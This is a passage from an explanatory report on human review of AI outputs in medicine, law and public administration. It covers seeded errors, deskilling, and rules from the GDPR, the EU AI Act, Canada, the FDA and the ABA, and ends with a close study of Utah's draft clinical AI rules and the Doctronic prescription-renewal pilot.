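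**Seeded errors** extend that practice into daily work. An organisation plants known mistakes among real outputs, records whether reviewers catch them, and removes any they miss before anyone acts on them. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Planting mistakes makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. It is also the only one of these remedies that measures how well the review works. But most of the evidence comes from other fields, and reviewers may learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

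Judging first has the most direct support, but none of these measures comes close to catching every error. Seeded errors are the most useful addition, because the organisation can use them to measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss.

### Do professionals lose the skill to check?

Reviewers can catch a wrong answer only if they know enough to doubt it, and relying on AI may leave them out of practice. The best-known medical evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI for finding growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

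The drop of 6 points has a margin of error of about 4.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. The 19 doctors were experienced, so the result is little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

Research on pilots suggests some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. If the same is true in medicine and law, doctors and lawyers may start to get worse at questioning diagnoses and legal arguments while they can still examine patients competently and write well.

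Losing a skill matters less if the AI does the task reliably and is always available. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division. Losing a skill matters most where the organisation still relies on the professional to catch the AI's errors. In the example of the 1,000 cases, the doctor can improve on the AI's judgement only in the 60 that the doctor alone gets right. If lack of practice cuts these to 30, the doctor will miss half of the AI's errors that a doctor could have caught before. The AI's test results won't show this, because its accuracy will still be 90 per cent.

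## What review do laws and professional rules require?

Most rules on AI review require a person who can overrule the system or who answers for its output. Few require that person to examine every output, and none of the main ones sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Some of the most demanding rules are also not yet in force:

| Rule | What the reviewer must do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
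|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision | In force since 2018 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Make the final decision if the impact is high | In force since 2019 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand the system and be able to overrule it | Passed in 2024, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
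| Utah's draft on clinical AI | Evaluate each output before it reaches the patient | Draft without a bill number |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance | Be able to check the basis of a recommendation | Published in January 2026, not binding |
| American Bar Association (ABA) Formal Opinion 512 | Verify output as far as the task requires | Advisory since July 2024 |
| Guidance for English and US federal judges | Check AI output and keep the decision | Advisory, from 2025 |

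### When is a score itself the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A typical example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

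European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under their guidelines, an organisation can't avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

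The same reasoning could apply to a score that an employer or a benefits office nearly always follows. But the court gave no percentage for "strongly", and officials who follow a score in 980 of 1,000 cases may have studied every file and usually found the score right, or they may have opened none. An investigator would need other evidence to tell the difference, such as how long each file was open.

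Canada's federal government sets out in advance which decisions a person must make. Before a department uses software to make or support an administrative decision, it must answer a questionnaire on topics including the people affected, the data and how easily the department could reverse a mistake. The answers produce a risk score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may make the decision without a person at levels I and II (up to 50 per cent of the maximum score), but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where harm is hard or impossible to reverse.

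A department can lower the level by taking precautions. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for measures such as consulting experts and checking data for bias, it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A score of 58 would fall to about 49, low enough that the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. Removing that requirement makes sense if the precautions prevent more errors than a reviewer would catch, but the questionnaire records only that the department took them.

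Canada's immigration department also uses software to find some routine visitor-visa applicants eligible, while officers decide on refusals. This protects applicants from automated refusals, but wrong approvals get less scrutiny, as in Medicare's pilot.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of oversight

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two situations. One is when the AI is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The other is when its use appears on a list in the Act's Annex III. The entries most relevant to medical, legal and demographic judgements are:

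- sorting emergency patients or emergency calls by urgency, and deciding who is eligible for public health services
- helping a court to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case
- assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, within limits
- helping officials to examine asylum, visa and residence applications, or to assess the risk a migrant poses
- filtering job applications, and deciding on promotion or dismissal

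A law firm's research chatbot is not on the list, because the entry on justice covers only systems for courts and for bodies that settle disputes in a similar way. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow preparatory task or checks work that a person has already finished. This exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals, so it could not cover a system that gives a defendant a risk score.

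The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices. They include using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as race, and predicting from profiling or personality traits alone whether an individual will commit a crime. A tool like COMPAS, which relies heavily on the criminal record, would more likely count as high-risk than as prohibited. These two bans have applied since February 2025.

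Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

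Articles 14 and 26 do not generally require anyone to examine each output. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example from a camera in a station. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities. For most other systems, a hospital or employer could assign one trained person to oversee thousands of outputs, if that is proportionate to the risk. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial followed bad advice.

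The duties for uses on the list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI within regulated products to 2 August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. Developers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

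Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that lawmakers have only postponed the problem, because the requirements for high-risk systems remain excessive. Someone who supports the requirements might instead object that patients, job applicants and asylum seekers must wait another 16 months for them to apply. Until then, these people can still use the GDPR, but only against decisions that count as solely automated.

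### Utah's definition of meaningful review

Utah may adopt a much stricter standard. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft on clinical AI on 24 November 2026 and wants a bill for the 2027 session, though it describes the text as "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) quotes the draft's main provisions.

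The draft divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and nothing happens until a licensed clinician decides. A directive system can act before any clinician sees its output, if it follows a written protocol approved in advance. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

To count as meaningful, a review has to take place before the patient receives the output. A licensed clinician must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" and have the power to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

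- checking only a sample of the outputs
- reviewing an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure that the software ran, or that no field of a form is blank, without judging the content
- letting the output take effect unless the clinician stops it
- relying on a clinician whose workload, deadlines or lack of information rule out a proper judgement of each output

Liu and Liu (2026) draw a similar line in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, which proposes five levels of autonomy, from systems that only inform to systems that manage a patient's care and adapt as they go. For review, the most important step is from the third level, where the AI prepares an order and a clinician must authorise it for that patient, to the fourth, where the AI can act within set limits without such authorisation. They classify each task separately, so one product could be at different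 levels for drafting a letter and ordering a blood test. They also stress that more autonomy is optional and that a hospital may have good reason to stay at a lower level.

Utah already has a system that may cross this line. Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for a $4 fee. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician is to check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug. After that, the system can send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, with about 10 per cent randomly sampled for safety. The system would then be autonomous under the draft, because nobody would check the other 90 per cent and the sampling would not count as review.

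Under the draft, companies could run directive and autonomous systems only with a regulatory mitigation agreement. Under Utah Code, this is a contract that lets a participant use AI despite a law that might impede it. Its terms can include reduced fines and reporting duties. Doctronic already has such a contract. The draft would not let any agreement waive liability for malpractice.

*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that Utah's prescription-renewal pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board had recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Part of the dispute is that renewing a prescription without this assessment assumes the patient's condition has not changed in a way that matters, when a new laboratory result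 could show that it has.

### Who answers for an error that nobody could see?

Utah's draft would also protect some clinicians who follow a wrong output. The law would presume that they had met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could defeat this presumption by proving that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error.

Suppose a discharge program assumes that every patient has help at home. If the screen reads "Assumes a carer at home" and the patient lives alone, the error is easy to detect, and the doctor probably loses the protection. If the screen shows only "Safe to discharge", it is less clear whether the doctor loses it. The patient's lawyer could argue that any careful doctor would have asked about help at home, whatever the software displayed.

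The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls the system would be liable like a health care provider. If several parties control it, a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The office's page *Policy Work* says the aim is to place responsibility "where the real decision was made". This would give developers of such systems a reason to reveal assumptions, but a doctor might have less reason to look for assumptions that the screen does not show.

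Liability also affects how reviewers behave, because doctors may fear a jury will punish them for rejecting an AI's advice. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient. The share was 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed, but 48.8 per cent when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

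In a second study, about 75 per cent of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag, 53 per cent did so. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect reviewers in court as well as against over-reliance, although these participants read summaries and did not sit through a trial.

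Utah's draft would require hospitals to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output and who is responsible for failures. Hospitals could not require staff to use a tool as a condition of employment. Tanner reports that 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026. Under a California law in force since January 2025, a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed clinician makes the decision.

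### What must an American hospital's software disclose?

Reviewers can look for false assumptions more easily if the developer has described how the tool works. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified hospital record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are outside its scope, which demographic data it uses and what data the developer trained it on.

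These facts could help a hospital do the target audit and check whether its patients resemble the training population. The agency in charge, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), once promoted them. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software developers.

From 28 December 2026, a new rule called HTI-5 removes the requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

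Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy tools, check their safety and decide whether to use them, rather than doctors on a ward. ONC did give way on other matters. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, while the final rule removes 14.

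The objection is strong because the purchasing decision affects every later patient, so the information can be useful even if no doctor reads it. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital group may get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can interpret them.

ONC's appeal to the discrimination rule also has a weakness, because the rule now matters more but providers have less information to help them comply with it. The rule, issued under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, forbids health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Providers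 could see from the source attributes which demographic data a tool used, and ONC's own leaflet presented the attributes as a way to help them comply.

The duty to search is also narrower than the general ban on discrimination. A hospital that looked only for tools with race among their inputs would have missed the care-management software that ranked patients by cost, even though using that software might have violated the ban.

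### The FDA's test of independent review

The FDA checks some clinical software before sale, but Congress exempted certain programs in 2016. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information to support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A chatbot that advises patients directly does not qualify.

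The FDA's guidance of January 2026 explains how the agency applies the test. It recommends that the software describe its intended users and patients, the data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in validation. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to pass, because a clinician has no time to review the basis of an alert. The 2022 version was stricter about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt.

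If a program passes, the clinician's review replaces the government's. The test is whether a clinician could check the basis for the program's output, and the FDA does not measure whether clinicians do so or how many errors they find. The basis is also hard to define for a language model. An answer may come with citations, but the dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues often misjudged whether the cited passages supported it. A list of sources can also leave out an important assumption, such as one about the patient's age.

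### What lawyers and judges have to check

American lawyers must follow their state's rules of professional conduct, which courts enforce. American Bar Association (ABA) Formal Opinion 512 explains how the ABA's model version of those rules applies to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of the tools they use, protect clients' confidential information and not rely on AI alone for tasks that call for professional judgement. Managers must set clear policies and train their staff.

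Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of some contracts against the originals and found them accurate may not need to read every other contract the tool summarises. Utah's draft would not accept checking only a sample as review of a clinical output.

If a lawyer checks 50 AI summaries of contracts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, or about 60 wrong summaries among 1,000 contracts. That may be acceptable when the client wants a rough overview before buying a company, but not if one missed clause could cancel the purchase. The lawyer also learns little about how the tool handles contracts from one country by testing it on contracts from another.

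Lawyers have a stricter, binding duty when they file in court. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. This rule predates ChatGPT by decades. Judges have used it to punish lawyers for citing invented cases, and it also covers the misuse of real ones.

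Under guidance updated in October 2025, English judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name and must read the underlying documents themselves. They may use AI, with checks, to summarise text and do administrative work. The guidance advises against using it for legal analysis, or for research that a judge can't verify independently.

The American federal courts have had interim guidance since July 2025. It permits judges and their staff to use AI but warns against delegating case decisions to it, and recommends that users independently verify its output. Individual courts can set their own policies. Neither country's guidance explains how to check a summary for a missing fact. A judge who reads only the passages that an AI has quoted can confirm their accuracy without noticing what the AI left out.

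The US courts have also considered a rule for AI output offered as evidence. An expert witness must use reliable methods and enough data, and apply the methods properly to the case. A lawyer could try to avoid these requirements by submitting a program's output without an expert. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same requirements to the output itself, except output from simple scientific instruments. A note to the proposal suggests asking whether the training data suit the case at hand, which directly checks for a population assumption.

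A committee of the federal courts published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Supporters want to close the gap, but critics fear that the rule could encourage lawyers to offer machine evidence without an expert whom the other side can cross-examine. Under the timetable for changing federal rules, it could not take effect before December 2027. It also would not cover many of the scores that matter most to defendants, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply to bail and sentencing.

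### Do review rules give false comfort?

In 2022 the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they were badly flawed. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they often miss an algorithm's errors and do not reliably improve its decisions. He also thought the policies make matters worse, because the promise of human review gives agencies a reason to adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who approved the output rather than on those who bought or built the system.

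In *Loomis*, the court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, even though the method behind it was secret and nobody had tested its accuracy on people in Wisconsin. The court relied partly on written warnings and judges' discretion to prevent misuse.

A review rule can do more harm than good if it leads agencies to choose worse systems. Suppose an agency could use a system that makes 100 serious errors a year, and reviewers would catch 40 of them, leaving 60. Now suppose that, because reviewers will check the output, the agency instead buys a cheaper system that makes 200 errors. If reviewers again catch 40 per cent, 120 remain, which is more than the better system would have made without review. Researchers have good evidence that reviewers miss many errors, but much less on whether review rules lead agencies to choose worse systems, so this part of Green's argument is more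 speculative.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that a person in the process can do more than correct errors. The person can also explain a decision, treat the applicant with respect, take responsibility or slow the process down. An asylum official who is no better than software at estimating age may still learn from a conversation that the applicant has a school certificate. The three scholars also complain that lawmakers often require a human without specifying what that person should do.

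The studies of dermatologists and of Dane County judges suggest that review also catches some errors. Dropping the review requirement without a better replacement would leave those errors uncorrected.

Green proposes such a replacement. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. This process would take time and money, and a small agency might have too few cases to test its reviewers properly. A national body could run the tests once for a tool that many agencies use, though each agency would still need to check its own working conditions.

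Utah's five exclusions partly address Green's criticism by ruling out the most superficial forms of review. But a clinician with enough time, information and authority can still miss most of the errors, and a hospital could meet the draft's definition without ever discovering this. Green's demand for evidence in advance is the better rule for decisions about liberty or asylum, where mistakes are least likely to be discovered later.

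## How should an organisation set its own review rules?

Laws leave most of the detail to the organisation, including which outputs a person checks and how much time that person has. A hospital, court or agency should focus its review on outputs where a mistake would be severe and hard to undo. It should work out how many hours this takes before it promises any review. It also needs a way to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, and a rule for when to switch the system off.

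### What published policies contain

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety problems, checks for risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should monitor a tool more closely the nearer it is to decisions about care. There is no minimum share of outputs for clinicians to review.

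Duke University's health system has a more detailed process, which Armando Bedoya and colleagues described in 2022. An algorithm goes through development, a silent trial, a test of its effect on care, and then general use, and a committee must approve each move to the next phase.

California's courts have had a rule since September 2025 that any court allowing generative AI must have a written policy. Staff must take reasonable steps to check AI material for accuracy and remove biased content, and must keep confidential information out of public chatbots. The rule does not cover judges when they decide cases. Each court has to decide what "reasonable" means, for example whether a clerk who uses an AI summary of a 40-page filing must read the filing too.

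Utah sets numerical review rules for some of its AI pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the strictest rules for systems that diagnose and treat, such as one for mild acne. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after the AI has agreed with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases, without missing any condition that should have stopped it. In the long term, doctors still check at least 10 per cent of cases each month.

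### Which outputs does a person check?

An organisation should sort uses, not products, because the same chatbot might confirm an appointment and suggest a dose. For each use, someone should write down the worst likely result of a wrong output, how soon anyone would notice and whether they could undo it. Three tiers are enough for most organisations:

| Tier | Examples | What a person reviews |
|---|---|---|
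| High | Discharging a patient, refusing a benefit, changing a dose | Every output, before it takes effect |
| Middle | Summarising contracts for a rough overview | A random sample, plus kinds of case that often go wrong |
| Low | Confirming an appointment | Exceptions only, such as complaints and outputs the software marks as uncertain |

Reviewing only exceptions is the weakest choice, because an output that rests on a false assumption usually looks normal. The software doesn't mark it as uncertain, and the person affected may not know there is anything to complain about.

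Some cases belong in a higher review tier than others of the same kind, such as an appointment letter to someone about to start cancer treatment.

### How many reviewers does it take?

Suppose a hospital puts a use in the high tier, the system produces 300 outputs a day, and a careful check of each takes 4 minutes. Checking them all takes 20 hours. If the hospital assigns one reviewer for 8 hours, that person has 96 seconds for each output, two-fifths of the time a careful check takes. The policy may still promise that a clinician reviews every output.

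To compare the options, suppose also that 9 of the 300 outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of mistakes in 4 minutes but only 30 per cent in 96 seconds:

| Option | Hours of review | Wrong outputs that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks all 300 in a hurry | 8 | 6.3 |
| More reviewers check all 300 properly | 20 | 3.6 |
| One reviewer checks 120 at random | 8 | 6.8 |
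| One reviewer checks the 120 riskiest, which contain 6 of the 9 mistakes | 8 | 5.4 |
| The hospital uses the system for only 120 typical cases | 8 | 1.4 |

*An invented example. The catch rates are assumptions, and a hospital would have to measure its own.*

The last option lets through the fewest of the system's mistakes, but staff then have to handle the other 180 cases without it and will make mistakes of their own. Hiring more reviewers makes sense if the hospital needs all 300 outputs. Nobody can review carefully for eight hours without a break, so if each person reviews for six hours a day, the hospital needs four people to cover the twenty hours of work.

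If the hospital can do neither, it should openly move the use to a lower tier and state the risk. A senior manager would sign a statement such as "A clinician checks the 120 riskiest outputs each day, and we expect about five wrong ones to reach patients." A manager unwilling to sign that should cut back the use instead.

The four minutes should come from timing careful reviewers on typical outputs, including the time to open the patient's record. A reviewer who reads only the output will be faster but can't notice that the patient lives alone.

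### Checking what the system screened out

Random checks catch few mistakes, as the table shows. Their main purpose is to measure how many mistakes there are, so the sample has to include cases in which the system recommended doing nothing.

Suppose software reads 1,000 referrals a month and marks 100 as urgent, and doctors review only those 100. They can find false alarms, but not urgent patients among the other 900. If they also check 100 of the 900 at random and find two urgent patients, the software probably misses about 18 a month. If they find none, it could still be missing as many as 27.

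It is best to draw separate samples from the cases the system flagged and those it screened out. A single random sample of 100 referrals would contain only about ten flagged ones, too few to measure false alarms. Medicare's pilot, by contrast, requires clinicians to review refusals but not approvals, so the required reviews won't catch mistaken approvals.

### Who can refuse, and what must the system pass?

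The policy should name a reviewer for each use, by role, and let that person reject an output without asking a manager. It should also give the reviewer enough time to check each output. If a clinic counts how many cases a reviewer finishes per hour but not how many mistakes they find, it rewards them for approving quickly.

The organisation should choose the tests and the pass marks before launch. A high-tier use needs at least a target audit, an omission test, a silent trial and error rates for the groups it will affect. The organisation should set the pass marks before it sees the results, because a team that has spent months on a system will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets.

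The organisation should repeat the tests after any change that could make the old results misleading:

- a new model version
- new instructions or settings
- a new group of patients or clients
- a change in the law or in medical guidelines
- a sudden rise or fall in how often reviewers reject outputs

A supplier can replace the model behind an online service without the customer noticing, so the contract should require advance notice.

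### Override logs and stopping rules

An override log records which version of the system was running, what it recommended, what the reviewer decided and why, and how long the review took. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, urged Utah to require records of when clinicians reject AI outputs, instead of assuming that oversight exists because a doctor is nominally involved.

A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve everything. Planted errors help to tell which. Suppose that in a month reviewers catch 20 real errors and half of the planted ones. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, the system made about 40 errors and reviewers missed about 20.

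Doctors also disagree with one another, so their disagreements with an AI need a baseline. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often people disagree among themselves. An AI that differs from a doctor in 9 per cent of cases is doing about as well as a colleague if two doctors disagree in about 8 per cent, but the same rate is a warning if they disagree in only about 2 per cent.

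A stopping rule sets out in advance which results require switching the system off and who can do so. Suppose a clinic checks 200 outputs a month and expects 1 per cent, or two, to be wrong. If it stops the system whenever it finds six or more mistakes in a month, it will stop needlessly about once every 60 months. If the error rate rises to 4 per cent, the clinic has about a four in five chance of stopping the system in the first month.

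Some events should stop a system at once. In Utah's diagnosis and treatment pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours and go back to full human review. Staff can take over only if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work, so an organisation that has cut the team that used to do it may be unable to follow its own stopping rule.

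### Utah's prescription pilot

The Doctronic pilot reduces review in stages. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or label, and the system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, then either recommends renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to renew controlled substances, start new medicines or change doses.

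The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. Doctors check the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before they go to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they go. From then on, doctors check 5 to 10 per cent each month, and each quarter they analyse the cases passed to a doctor. Doctronic must log every decision and report monthly, and the state can end the pilot at any time. The review plan lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks.

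The state has since made the first phase longer. Each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own, and the state must still approve the move to the second phase. This is an improvement, but even if doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent. The groups may also mix very different risks. The agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. If the state uses these classes as its groups, 250 renewals that are mostly for aspirin will be weak evidence about apixaban.

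Doctronic's own doctors judged the first five months. From the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, 1,000 requests would divide up like this:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
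| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor found this too cautious | 87 |

The last row exists only because doctors also reviewed the cases in which the AI declined to renew. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients a delay, but the AI could also approve renewals that it now correctly declines.

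Doctronic has publicly cited 97 per cent agreement with doctors, but the first doctor agreed with only 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. The higher figure also counts renewals that a second doctor approved after the first had not. No second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. If two doctors each approved 91 per cent of renewals independently, 99 per cent of renewals would have at least one doctor's approval, but only 83 per cent would have both.

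Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites newer state data that journalists obtained, covering January to September 2026. It reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. At most two groups of medicines can therefore have reached 250 renewals. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety.

If those 13 were among the fewer than 600, the rate was above 2 per cent. At that rate, the second phase's 1,000 patients would include more than 20 such renewals, all of which would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw them. In the third phase, a 10 per cent sample would find only about one in ten of them. Not all of these would cause harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, describes the disagreements rated so far as carrying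 at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The state had heard of no serious incident, but it had no robust evidence of benefit.

### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed the April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

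The state refused the next day, mainly on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether the AI can work without this review. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The most serious objection is that the AI and its reviewers may both lack information they need. Levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on the list, requires regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found nothing in public documents showing that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The system asks patients about their tests, on the assumption that they know and remember the answers. The reviewing doctors judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient wrongly said that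 a blood test was up to date, the AI and the doctor could both approve the renewal, and the log would show only that they agreed.

Doctronic's strongest reply is that ordinary renewals are often no better. In its proposal to the state, the company argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time may catch problems that a busy clinic misses. But a clinic usually has the patient's record, and nobody has published a comparison of AI and clinic renewals.

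The state could settle much of this before the second phase by having independent doctors compare a random sample of renewals with the patients' full records. So far it has recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review Doctronic's results. This partly addresses an objection from Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy. She had objected that there were no plans for an independent evaluation, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

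### How liability changes what reviewers do

A reviewer also thinks about what will happen in court. Nonalgorithmic describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues about a missed brain bleed. People were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, unless they knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on every flag. Suppose software flags 60 of 1,000 scans, and 12 of the 60 patients have a brain bleed. The radiologist would normally accept ten of the flags, all correct, and dismiss 50, including two real bleeds. If fear of a lawsuit leads the radiologist to order another scan for all 50, the hospital finds two more bleeds and does 48 needless scans. That may be worthwhile for a brain bleed, but would be much harder to justify if the next step were surgery.

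Such defensive practice also makes the override log misleading. The radiologist now rejects no flags, so the software appears to be right every time. Reviewers may worry that a patient's lawyer will use the log to show that they ignored a warning. An organisation can reduce this fear by measuring the false-alarm rate in its own cases and recording it with each flag, and by promising not to punish a reviewer who gives a sensible reason for rejecting an output.

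Participants in Bernstein's second study were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the flag, so a hospital could also require a recorded first reading for its high-tier uses. If this added one minute to each of 300 daily reviews, the hospital would have to staff another five hours of work a day.

Liability rules can also leave nobody with a strong reason to check. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires a doctor's name on every renewal. But the state promises not to discipline a doctor whose only role is to be that named prescriber, as long as the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. Researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic report that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require arbitration. State policy bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance.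 Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legal protection for doctors who use AI. A law that protected doctors only when they followed the AI, or only when they overrode it, would encourage them to do so even when that was the wrong choice. Utah's draft presumption covers a clinician who acts on a wrong output, but a doctor who rejects a correct one also needs protection. A fairer rule would protect a doctor who recorded a reasonable judgement, whether or not it matched the AI's, and let an injured patient claim against the hospital or the developer.
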